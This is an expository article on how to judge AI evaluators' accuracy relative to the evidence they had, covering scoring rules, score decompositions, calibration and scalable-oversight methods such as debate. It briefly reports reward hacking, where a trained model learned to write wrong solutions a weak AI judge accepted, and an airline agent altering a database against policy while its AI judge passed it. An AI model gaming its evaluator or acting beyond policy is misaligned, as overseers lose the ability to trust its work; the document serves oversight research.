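# Judging an evaluator's accuracy relative to the information the evaluator had

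## Two reasons an evaluator can be wrong

An evaluator, or judge, is a person or AI model that gives a verdict on whether an AI system's output is correct. The verdict may be a yes or no, or a probability ("70% likely to be correct"). Developers need these verdicts because there is no list of right answers for much of what AI systems produce, such as a new piece of research or an agent's afternoon of work in a customer database.

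During training, an evaluator's verdicts serve as feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their scores, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that score well. In a variant called RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the scores instead. Evaluators also grade systems already in use. A company whose AI agent handles airline bookings usually has no record of how each booking should have ended. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes the usual substitute, in which a language model reads the transcript and passes or fails the agent. People also review research done by AI systems, including research into whether the next AI system is safe. A reviewer may have to decide how much an experiment matters, and according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a mistake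 about this could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment.

Errors in training feedback are especially troublesome because the model learns to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's scores as the reward. The scores kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call reward hacking.

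A consistent evaluator can also be wrong. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes and had an AI judge assess each one twice. The judge's two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's answer key on only 56.2% of episodes.

### The same wrong verdict from two causes

Suppose a town asks two engineers to check a contractor's report on a bridge repair. According to page 4, the new bolts arrived on 9 March, but according to page 12, they passed their strength test on 3 March, six days earlier. Ana has the whole report but doesn't notice the contradiction. Ben's copy stops at page 11, and nothing in it indicates that there are more pages. Both engineers wrongly approve the report.

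Ana made an error of judgment, because she had the evidence and a careful reader would have used it. Ben erred because he was missing evidence, and a better engineer with the same eleven pages would have approved the report too. An evaluator's evidence set is everything the evaluator could take into account when giving the verdict. Ana's evidence set was the full evidence, while Ben's was only part of it. The fair standard for each is the best verdict on the evidence, which is the probability of the truth given the evidence set. No evaluator with only that evidence can beat this standard on average.

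"Judgment" here covers ability as well as care. In the mathematics experiment, the judge saw each question and the whole written solution, so it had everything it needed to check the answer, but it was not good enough at mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues had it solve the problems itself, it got about two thirds of them right. People can misjudge the evidence they have for other reasons too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points to the beliefs evaluators hold before they read anything, and to the risk that they defer too readily to a system they think knows more than they do.

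Most real evaluators will have some of both problems. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, as in one of Im's episodes. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so even though the airline's policy forbids it. The conversation ends politely, and the AI judge passes it. Perhaps the judge did not have the policy, or perhaps it would have passed the episode either way.

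### Why accuracy cannot separate them

Suppose Ana and Ben go on to check a hundred reports each, Ana with the full texts and Ben with shortened copies, and each gets 70 right. An ideal reader would get all 100 right from the full texts but only 70 from the shortened copies. Although their scores are the same, Ana's 30 errors come from poor judgment and Ben's come from the missing text. If Ana takes a course and improves to 80, she ranks above Ben on accuracy, even though she still makes 20 errors that an ideal reader would avoid and he makes none. Seeing this requires knowing how many reports an ideal reader would get right with the same pages, which Ana's and Ben's scores don't show.

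A single error is even weaker evidence about an evaluator's judgment. If the evidence supports exactly 60% confidence in a claim, an evaluator who reports 60% and approves the claim will be wrong in four out of ten such cases without any lapse of judgment. Over ten independent cases of this kind, the chance of a perfect record is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

A careless evaluator who tossed a coin on the same claims would be wrong five times in ten. An observer who starts with even odds on whether the original evaluator or the coin-tosser is at work, and then sees one wrong verdict, should raise the probability of the coin-tosser from 50% to 5/9, about 56%. Telling the two apart takes roughly 150 verdicts by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Those verdicts would still not show whether more evidence was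 available.

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how confident the evaluator was. An evaluator who is 60% sure and one who is 99% sure both answer "correct", and when the claim turns out false they look equally bad. In much of the work on the subject, evaluators therefore give probabilities, which are graded with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, evaluators get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

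### Judging a decision by its result

People find it hard to ignore the result when they judge somebody's thinking, even when they know everything the other person knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated fifteen medical decisions. One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The questionnaire included two versions of this case, placed well apart, one in which the operation succeeds and one in which the man dies. The students rated the decision, and the quality of the thinking behind it, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

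The physician faced the same odds both times, so the two ratings should match, but they averaged 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Over all seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9.3%. They gave equal ratings in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the measured bias smaller. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven had still shown the bias in their ratings.

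Twenty students is a small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought that outcomes should count, so much of the gap may reflect a view they openly held rather than a mistake. The 44 people who said that outcomes should definitely or probably not count still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, but with so few people the size of that gap is uncertain.

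Outcome bias can also lead people to rate a worse thinker above a better one. In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey told students about a classmate who drew two cards. Each red card paid $20 to the classmate and $20 to the student. In one condition the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown make-up and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the first deck is short of reds, than after a red one. Yet among students who heard that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among those who heard that the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

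These experiments concern medical decisions and gambles, not checks of an AI system's work, but the reasoning carries over because it depends only on who knew what. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision maker knew, what only the person assessing the decision knows, and what both know. They gave their subjects all the odds the decision maker had, so the outcome added no evidence about the quality of the thinking. However, someone who doesn't know what a physician knew may reasonably take a death as a sign of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their assessors about what they knew.

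Anyone grading an evaluator therefore has to establish first what evidence the evaluator had. If Ben's employer does not know which pages he received, his wrong approval counts somewhat against him. It stops counting against him once the employer knows which pages he received and that they supported approval. Outcomes become useful again over many cases, because they show how often claims that looked a certain way turned out to be true.

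A related error, hindsight bias, can distort the diagnosis. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed to someone who did not. Once the town knows about the bolts, the dates on pages 4 and 12 seem conspicuous. A reader who has not heard the answer can better judge whether Ana missed something obvious.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

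Ben needs page 12. Ana already has that page but overlooked it, so giving her more documents wouldn't help. She needs training, or the town needs a different engineer.

In Im's study, human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent changed the database although the policy forbade it. The AI judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, and still passed nearly all of them when Im gave it the policy document or the complete transcript. A stronger model passed only 6. Eleven cases are few, but they suggest that poor judgment was a larger part of the problem than missing evidence, even though missing evidence would have been a reasonable guess. When the stronger model also had the policy, it caught all 11, but it wrongly failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly.

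Sometimes a judge cannot be given all the evidence, because it is too long for any judge to read or only the AI system knows it, and there is no better judge to hire. The remaining option is then to change the procedure by which evidence reaches the judge.

**Scalable oversight** refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a reader who needs an AI's help to correct a long AI-written report on public policy or science because they don't understand the subject well enough to do it alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) described the more sophisticated proposals, including debate and market making, as empirically unproven. Researchers have since tested both, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models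 Do Not* (2026) notes that the results for debate are mixed.

**Information asymmetry** means that one party has evidence the other lacks. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) created it deliberately by letting the experts read a whole science-fiction story while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks of this kind with tasks in which the judge sees everything the experts see and lacks only their skill. Ben's position resembles the first kind of task, and Ana's resembles the second.

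In **debate**, two experts argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, before a less informed or less able judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to bring out facts that hurt the other's case, so the judge may learn what matters without reading everything. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin.

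**Consultancy** is the usual comparison for debate. A single expert advises the judge, who can ask questions. Half the time, the experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer to argue for. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable system tries to convince a person who cannot check it.

**Market making** comes from Evan Hubinger's 2020 essay *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what the evaluator will believe at the end, a second is rewarded for arguments that move the evaluator away from that prediction, and the two repeat this until the prediction stops changing. Because the first model is predicting the evaluator's belief, the prediction can settle on a falsehood if the evaluator reasons badly from the arguments. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version without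 a human, in which one model states a probability and a copy of it argues for a change, for at most ten rounds.

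## Splitting a score into missing evidence and poor judgment

We could not tell Ana's oversights from Ben's missing pages by accuracy alone. But if an evaluator reports probabilities, the average score splits exactly into a part due to missing evidence, a part due to judgment, and a remainder that even an ideal reader of the full evidence could not avoid. The split works only for certain scores, and to use it we must know what the evidence supported.

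### Two scores that reward honest reports

Let Y be 1 if the claim under review is true and 0 if it is false, and let q be the probability that the evaluator reports. The Brier score is the squared error, (Y − q)², so lower is better. A report of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and, for yes-or-no questions, is twice the version used here.

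To see why gaming the Brier score does not pay, suppose the true chance of the claim is p. A report of q costs (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The evaluator can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

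Some natural-looking scores fail this test, including the absolute difference between Y and q. An evaluator who thinks a claim is 60% likely has an expected penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for saying 100%, so this score rewards exaggeration.

The logarithmic score is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. A report of 70% scores 0.36 if the claim is true and 1.20 if it is false. If the true chance is p, the expected score changes with q at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it. The expected score is therefore lowest at q = p, so the logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly on extreme mistakes. A Brier score never exceeds 1, whereas an evaluator who gives a true claim a probability of zero gets an infinite logarithmic score.

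### What more evidence is worth to an ideal reader

Let F be the evaluator's evidence set and pF the probability that Y is 1 given F. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting* that, under any strictly proper score, pF has a better expected score than any other report that uses only F.

They then compared two evidence sets, F and a larger set G that contains it. The best verdict on G always has an expected score at least as good as the best verdict on F, because a reader with G can ignore the extra material and report pF. The expected scores are equal only if the two verdicts are the same, which happens when the extra evidence has no bearing on the truth for someone who already has F. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, use the same result to design payments that reward people for finding better information.

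The theorem concerns averages, so more evidence can still make a single verdict worse, as when a true but misleading fact moves someone away from the right answer. The theorem also assumes that the judge uses the evidence ideally. Real judges may do worse with more to read, as the stronger AI judge in Im's airline study did on correctly handled episodes.

### The three parts

Take a judge whose report q depends only on F, and let pG be the best verdict on the full evidence G. The judge's error is the sum of three gaps:

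Y − q = (Y − pG) + (pG − pF) + (pF − q)

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross terms. Each cross term averages to zero:

- **(Y − pG) with (pG − pF).** Among cases with the same full evidence, the second gap is a fixed number. The first averages to zero, because pG is by definition the average of Y in those cases.
- **(Y − pG) with (pF − q).** The same argument applies, since F is part of G and the second gap is again fixed.
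- **(pG − pF) with (pF − q).** Among cases with the same F, the second gap is fixed, and pG averages to pF.

Only the squares are left. The average of (Y − pG)² equals the average of pG(1 − pG), since that is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with chance pG. Writing E for the average over all cases,

E[(Y − q)²] = E[pG(1 − pG)] + E[(pG − pF)²] + E[(pF − q)²]

*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) gives this proof in full. The score has three parts: the uncertainty that even an ideal reader of the full evidence would face, the loss from missing evidence, and the loss from poor judgment.

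The judgment part depends only on F and the report, so it doesn't change with the choice of G, but the other two parts do. If G includes the answer, pG is always 0 or 1, the remaining uncertainty is zero, and everything apart from judgment counts as missing evidence. A figure for missing evidence therefore means little without a description of G.

The remaining uncertainty also makes it risky to compare judges who worked on different questions. One judge may score better only because their questions were easier to settle. Gneiting and Raftery consider forecasters' scores directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations.

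### An overconfident judge

In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) constructed a small table of probabilities to study what a seller of information would choose to reveal. The table covers an unspecified event and two pieces of evidence: I1, which they suggest reading as a persuasive claim, and I2, as context that weakens it.

Suppose the event is that an AI-written program has a serious bug. I1 is 1 if an automatic checker flags the program, and I2 is 1 if the checker often raises false alarms on programs of that type. The judge sees I1 but not I2, and reports a 70% chance of a bug whenever the program is flagged.

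| Flag (I1) | False-alarm type (I2) | Share of programs | Chance of a bug, pG | Best verdict from the flag alone, pF | Judge's report, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15/32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No | Yes | 15/32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Yes | No | 1/24 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 1/48 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

One program in sixteen has a flag. Two thirds of those have a 0.5 chance of a bug and one third have a 0.2 chance, which is why the best verdict from the flag alone is 0.4. The three parts are:

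- **Remaining uncertainty:** 15/16 × 0.08 × 0.92 + 1/24 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 1/48 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08275
- **Missing evidence:** 1/24 × (0.5 − 0.4)² + 1/48 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.00125
- **Judgment:** 1/16 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.005625

They add up to 0.089625. Scoring the judge directly gives the same total. Programs without a flag contribute 15/16 × 0.0736 = 0.069, and flagged programs contribute 1/16 × (0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7²) = 0.020625.

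About 92% of this judge's score is uncertainty that nobody with this evidence could remove. Of the rest, poor judgment accounts for 4.5 times as much as missing evidence. Teaching the judge to report 40% for flagged programs would improve the score by 0.005625. Revealing each program's type would improve it by only 0.00125 if the judge's errors of judgment still hurt the score as much as before. A judge who learned the type and used it perfectly would gain both amounts, 0.006875 in all.

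The overconfidence also cancels most of the benefit of the flag. Someone who saw no evidence and always reported the overall bug rate of 10% would score 0.09. Ideal use of the flag lowers that to 0.084, an improvement of 0.006, but this judge's overconfidence raises the score by 0.005625.

How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on what evidence the judge already has. Learning the type of program is worth 0.00125 to an ideal reader who has seen the flag, but only about 0.0002 to one who hasn't, because the chance of a bug given the type alone ranges from just 8.5% to 11.4%. When a judge receives evidence in stages, the gains from the stages add up to the total, but the credit for each item depends on the order in which the items arrived.

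### The logarithmic version

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, proved that every proper score splits in this way. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) had already extended a related split, which compares a forecaster with the overall base rate, from the Brier score to every strictly proper one. For the logarithmic score, the parts are standard quantities from information theory:

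E[logarithmic score] = H(Y | G) + I(Y; G | F) + E[KL(pF ‖ q)]

H(Y | G), the conditional entropy of Y given G, is the average logarithmic score of an ideal reader of the full evidence, so it measures the uncertainty that remains given that evidence. For a single case with chance p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half.

The loss from missing evidence is the conditional mutual information, I(Y; G | F) = H(Y | F) − H(Y | G). This is how much the entropy of Y falls when an ideal reader who has F sees the rest of G.

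The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(pF ‖ q), is the extra logarithmic penalty an evaluator should expect for reporting q when the chance is pF. It equals pF ln(pF/q) + (1 − pF) ln((1 − pF)/(1 − q)). It is zero only when the report equals the best verdict, and infinite if the evaluator gives zero probability to an outcome that could happen. The loss from judgment is the average of this divergence.

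*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), a paper about the information language models keep when they compress text, has an example that separates the last two quantities. The target is a pair of independent fair coin tosses. If a record keeps only the first toss, it is missing one toss's worth of information, which no reader can recover. If the record keeps both tosses in reverse order, nothing is missing, but a reader who assumes the original order will get the pair wrong half the time.

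For the judge of flagged programs, the logarithmic score splits into 0.30065 for remaining uncertainty, 0.00276 for missing evidence and 0.01200 for judgment, for a total of 0.31541. These numbers are on a different scale from the Brier figures, so only their proportions can be compared. Judgment is about 4.4 times as large as missing evidence, close to the Brier ratio. The two ratios would differ much more for a more extreme judge. If the judge reported 99% for each flagged program, the ratio would be about 17 on the Brier score and 47 on the logarithmic score.

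Whether missing evidence or poor judgment looks worse can depend on the score. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated forecasts of how long 10,000 products would last. Each product's lifetime was the sum of three random periods. One forecaster knew only the first period but made ideal use of it. Another knew the first two but overestimated the average length of the third by a factor of three. On the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as lifetimes, the less informed forecaster did slightly better, with 0.949 against 1.001 (lower is better). On the logarithmic score, the overoptimistic forecaster did much better, with 1.429 against 1.858.

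As the theorem requires, both scores ranked the same forecaster first among the five simulated. That forecaster knew the first two periods and used them correctly, scoring 0.495 and 0.992. An improper score that Taggart and colleagues included for comparison instead favored a forecaster who had the same evidence but expected the third period to be half its true average length. Splitting the improper score would have been worthless here, because its best value went to a forecaster who had misread the evidence.

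### The same loss under two names

Machine-learning researchers use a very similar split, but its terms can mislead a reader who wants to know what evidence a judge had. *Beyond calibration* (2022), following work by Kull and Flach, divides a classifier's loss into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Tasche suggests "information gap loss" as another name for grouping loss. In these papers, the smaller evidence set is usually the classifier's output, and the larger one is the input it received. Grouping loss then comes from information that the classifier had but failed to carry into its answer.

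An example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado shows the difference. Two kinds of case are equally common. The answer is yes 90% of the time in one kind and 10% of the time in the other. A classifier that reports 50% for every case has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.09 is irreducible and 0.16 is grouping loss.

Now suppose the classifier is a judge. If the judge could not tell the two kinds of case apart, 50% was the best verdict available, and the 0.16 is a loss from missing evidence. If the judge could tell them apart, the loss is from poor judgment. The reports and outcomes are identical in both situations, so determining which one holds also requires establishing what was in F.

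### When a judge knows more than the record shows

The three-part split assumes that the judge's report depends only on F. In practice, a researcher records what the judge saw and treats that record as F, but the judge may know something the record leaves out. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a physician whose free-form notes contain information missing from the electronic health record.

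In that situation, the cross terms no longer have to vanish. Using the recorded F, the expected Brier score is

E[(Y − q)²] = E[pF(1 − pF)] + E[(pF − q)²] − 2E[(Y − pF)(q − pF)]

The last term is twice the average covariance between the truth and the report among cases with the same recorded evidence. It is positive if the judge tends to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false claims with the same recorded evidence.

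Suppose a second judge of the programs secretly knows the type of each one and always reports pG. This judge scores 0.08275, which beats the 0.084 scored by the best verdict on the recorded evidence. A researcher who measured only the average squared distance between the reports and pF would get 0.00125 and record it as poor judgment, although the judge made no errors of judgment. The missing cross term, −0.0025, accounts for the difference between 0.084 + 0.00125 and the judge's actual score.

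A judge with hidden knowledge can still score badly. Suppose a third judge also knows the type of each program but overstates the risk, reporting 90% and 60% for flagged programs where the chances are 50% and 20%. This judge scores 0.09275, worse than the judge who saw only the flag. The reports still track the truth among flagged programs, which the covariance would reveal. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) likewise notes that an algorithm may outperform experts who predict badly, even though they have useful information that it lacks.

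Randomness in a judge's reports is less of a problem. An AI judge may give different probabilities when it reads the same transcript twice. If this variation is unrelated to both the truth and the unseen evidence, the covariance is zero and the split still holds. The random variation then counts as a loss from judgment.

The split describes long-run averages, so a judge can also seem to beat the best verdict by luck. On any flagged program that has a bug, the overconfident judge's 70% scores better than the correct 40%. Over ten flagged programs, the overconfident judge scores better overall whenever six or more have bugs, which happens about one time in six. Only one program in sixteen has a flag, so collecting ten flagged programs would take about 160 programs.

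### Why accuracy gives only a ceiling

For yes-or-no verdicts based on F, the best policy is to say yes when pF is above one half and no when it is below. The chance of being right in each case is then the larger of pF and 1 − pF, so the highest accuracy the evidence allows is

E[max(pF, 1 − pF)]

The gap between the ceiling and 100% is called the Bayes error. It depends only on the true probabilities, and *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows how to estimate it without training a classifier. In the first section's example, Ben's ceiling was 70% and he reached it, while Ana's ceiling was 100%.

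An evaluator whose long-run accuracy falls below the ceiling has made errors of judgment, but one who reaches it may still have reported the wrong probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery classify accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, because a report of 51% gets the same score as a report of 99%.

For the programs in the table, the accuracy ceiling with the flag alone is 15/16 × 0.92 + 1/16 × 0.6 = 90%. A judge who reports a 1% chance of a bug for every program reaches it. The overconfident judge says that flagged programs have bugs, is right about only 40% of them, and scores 88.75%. Accuracy therefore ranks the judge who ignores the flag higher. The Brier score reverses the order, because the judge who always says 1% has a judgment loss of 0.0141, two and a half times the overconfident judge's.

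Accuracy can also fail to reflect the value of evidence. Learning each program's type improves the best possible Brier score by 0.00125, but the highest possible accuracy stays at exactly 90% because no program's chance of a bug rises above one half.

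## Calibration among cases that look the same to the evaluator

In the last section we could use the exact chance of a bug because the table gave it. For a real evaluator we normally have only the reports and, later, the outcomes. We usually check these for calibration. An evaluator is calibrated if 70% of the claims rated 70% likely are true, 20% of the claims rated 20% likely are true, and so on for every probability the evaluator uses.

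The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, define it by sorting the cases by report. For each reported value p, let n be the number of cases with that report and p̂ the share of them in which the claim was true. With T cases in all,

ECE = Σ (n/T) |p̂ − p|

The overconfident judge from the last section errs only on flagged programs, which are one in sixteen. It reports 70% for them instead of 40%, so its long-run ECE is 1/16 × 0.3, or about 0.019. A judge that reported 10% for flagged programs would have the same ECE, because ECE ignores the direction of the error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence.

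### Murphy's split and the judge who always says 10%

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score in a way that needs only reports and outcomes. Let f(q) be the share of true claims among cases with report q, and let ȳ be the share of true claims overall. Then

E[(Y − q)²] = E[(f(q) − q)²] − E[(f(q) − ȳ)²] + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Murphy called the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is zero for a calibrated evaluator, and lower is better. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses clearer names for the first two, miscalibration and discrimination. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes resolution as the part of the uncertainty that the reports explain. Resolution is subtracted because it improves the score. It also ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out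 that a classifier that gets every case exactly backwards has the highest possible resolution, though its reliability term is 1, the worst possible.

For the programs in the last section, uncertainty is the 0.09 that someone who knew only the overall bug rate would score, so it is the same for every judge. The other terms differ:

| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Loss from judgment |
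|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes ideal use of the flag | 0 | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0 |
| Reports 70% for flagged programs | 0.005625 | 0.006 | 0.089625 | 0.005625 |
| Always reports 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| Always reports 1% | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.0981 | 0.0141 |

The judge who always reports 10% is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the programs have bugs. But this judge saw every flag and ignored them all, and loses more through poor judgment than the overconfident judge does.

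To see how calibration can miss this, split the loss from judgment once more. Among cases with the same report, the best verdict pF averages to f(q), so the cross term vanishes and

E[(pF − q)²] = E[(f(q) − q)²] + E[(pF − f(q))²]

The first term on the right is Murphy's reliability. The second is the grouping loss from the last section, which comes from evidence the evaluator had but left out of the report. A calibration check measures only the first term. For the judge who always says 10%, the whole loss is in the second term.

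*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states more generally that a prediction is calibrated if and only if it is the best prediction on some set of information. For the constant 10%, that set is empty. A calibrated evaluator has therefore judged some set of information well, but possibly a much smaller set than they had. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) notes that such reports may be useless for decisions that should differ from case to case.

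A well-informed forecaster can also fail a calibration test that a worse one passes. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compares two models that forecast the daily variance of US stock-index futures from 2008 to 2022. The model that uses price movements within each trading day scored much better, at 1.775 against 2.522 (lower is better). But a standard test rejected its calibration (p = 0.001) and did not reject the other model's (p = 0.991). Miscalibration added only 0.034 to its score, while its better discrimination lowered the score by 0.781. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that bank regulators, who rely on calibration tests, may reject the better forecasts.

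### Grouping cases by what the evaluator saw

Checking calibration separately among cases that looked the same to the evaluator can reveal errors that an overall check misses. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates this with a weather forecaster in a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, but miscalibrated on odd-numbered days, because it rains on all of them or none of them. Dawid's strictest test checks every subset of days that an observer could pick out from the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two rainy days. It excludes other information because using it would be unfair to the forecaster.

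An evaluator has information-conditional calibration if, in every group of cases defined by the evidence set F, the average report matches the frequency of true claims. When all cases in a group have the same evidence and get the same report, the long-run gap between the average report and that frequency is exactly q − pF. The average squared gap over all such groups is the loss from judgment.

The check detects both judges' errors among flagged programs, where the overconfident judge is 30 points too high and the judge who always says 10% is 30 points too low. Among programs without a flag, the overconfident judge is right and the other is 2 points too high, which accounts for the small difference between their losses.

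Suppose someone instead grouped the flagged programs by false-alarm type, which the judge could not see. In one group, 50% of the programs would have bugs, and in the other, 20%. A judge who correctly reported 40% for every flagged program would seem wrong in both groups, but these gaps come from evidence the judge didn't have.

If two forecasters use only the same information and both pass Dawid's test on every subset of this kind, their probabilities must converge as the cases accumulate. In principle, the test therefore determines the best verdict, but only in the limit, and any finite number of individual reports could still be wrong.

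### Names for the same idea

This check has no standard name. Dawid calls it information-based calibration. Dimitriadis and Puke call a forecast "conditionally calibrated" with respect to an information set, or "auto-calibrated" when that set contains only the forecast itself, which is ordinary calibration. Holzmann and Eulert call a forecast "ideal" if it makes perfect use of its information set. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015), a "cross-ideal" forecaster also makes perfect use of what the other forecasters know.

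The nearest term in machine learning is multicalibration, from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. The original aim was fairness, so the groups were sets of people. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes a weaker condition called multiaccuracy, which requires only that predictions be right on average in each group. When a group mixes several kinds of evidence, predictions can meet this weaker condition even if they are too high in some cases and too low in others, because the errors can cancel.

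Neither condition requires the groups to be defined by information the predictor had. A researcher has to add that restriction to use multicalibration as a test of judgment.

Calibration can be good overall but poor within some groups of cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that a multilingual model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 over all its Portuguese test cases but 0.312 on those about dates and times.

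*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to AI judges that predict which of two anonymous answers a person would prefer. It groups cases by which answer came first, which was longer, and whether either came from the judge's own model family. A correction trained on past human choices reduced the errors in these groups by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. The correction used only the text of the answers and the judge's stated confidence, so much of the gain probably came from evidence the judge had misread. Some may also have come from the past human choices, which the judge had not seen.

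The judge can see an answer's position and length, but it isn't told which model wrote the answer. A calibration gap in the groups based on model family is therefore evidence of poor judgment only if knowing the model would not help predict people's preferences once the text is known.

Another approach holds the question fixed and varies the evidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) studied how well language models predict whether they will answer correctly, which is a different task from judging someone else's answer. For questions that need three paragraphs of evidence, they showed models none, some or all of the three, usually filling the gaps with irrelevant paragraphs so that the length would not give the answer away. They prove that a model can be perfectly calibrated by reporting its average success rate on each question, whatever evidence it has.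 Such a model does the same thing as the 10% judge, but separately for each question. For one 27-billion-parameter model, rescaling the confidence lowered the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.123, and training on varied evidence lowered it to 0.092.

### Carrying out the check

1. Save exactly what the evaluator received in each case, including the point at which any long document was cut off, together with the report.
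2. Choose the groups from this record before looking at any outcomes. A group might be "flagged programs" or "transcripts that include the airline's policy". Anyone who chooses groups after seeing the errors can nearly always find one in which the evaluator looks bad.
3. Find out which claims were true by a method that doesn't depend on the evaluator.
4. In each group, subtract the share of true claims from the average report, and calculate an interval for the gap. Suppose 20 of 50 flagged programs have bugs. A 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 28% to 54%, so a judge who reports 70% is probably between 16 and 42 points too high.
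5. Allow for the number of groups. If there are 20 independent groups and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a perfect evaluator has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the 5% by 20 fixes this, but a gap must then be about 3 standard errors wide to count, instead of 2. If 70% were the right report for the 50 flagged programs, the standard error would be 6.5 points. The observed gap of 30 points is 4.6 times that, so it still counts.

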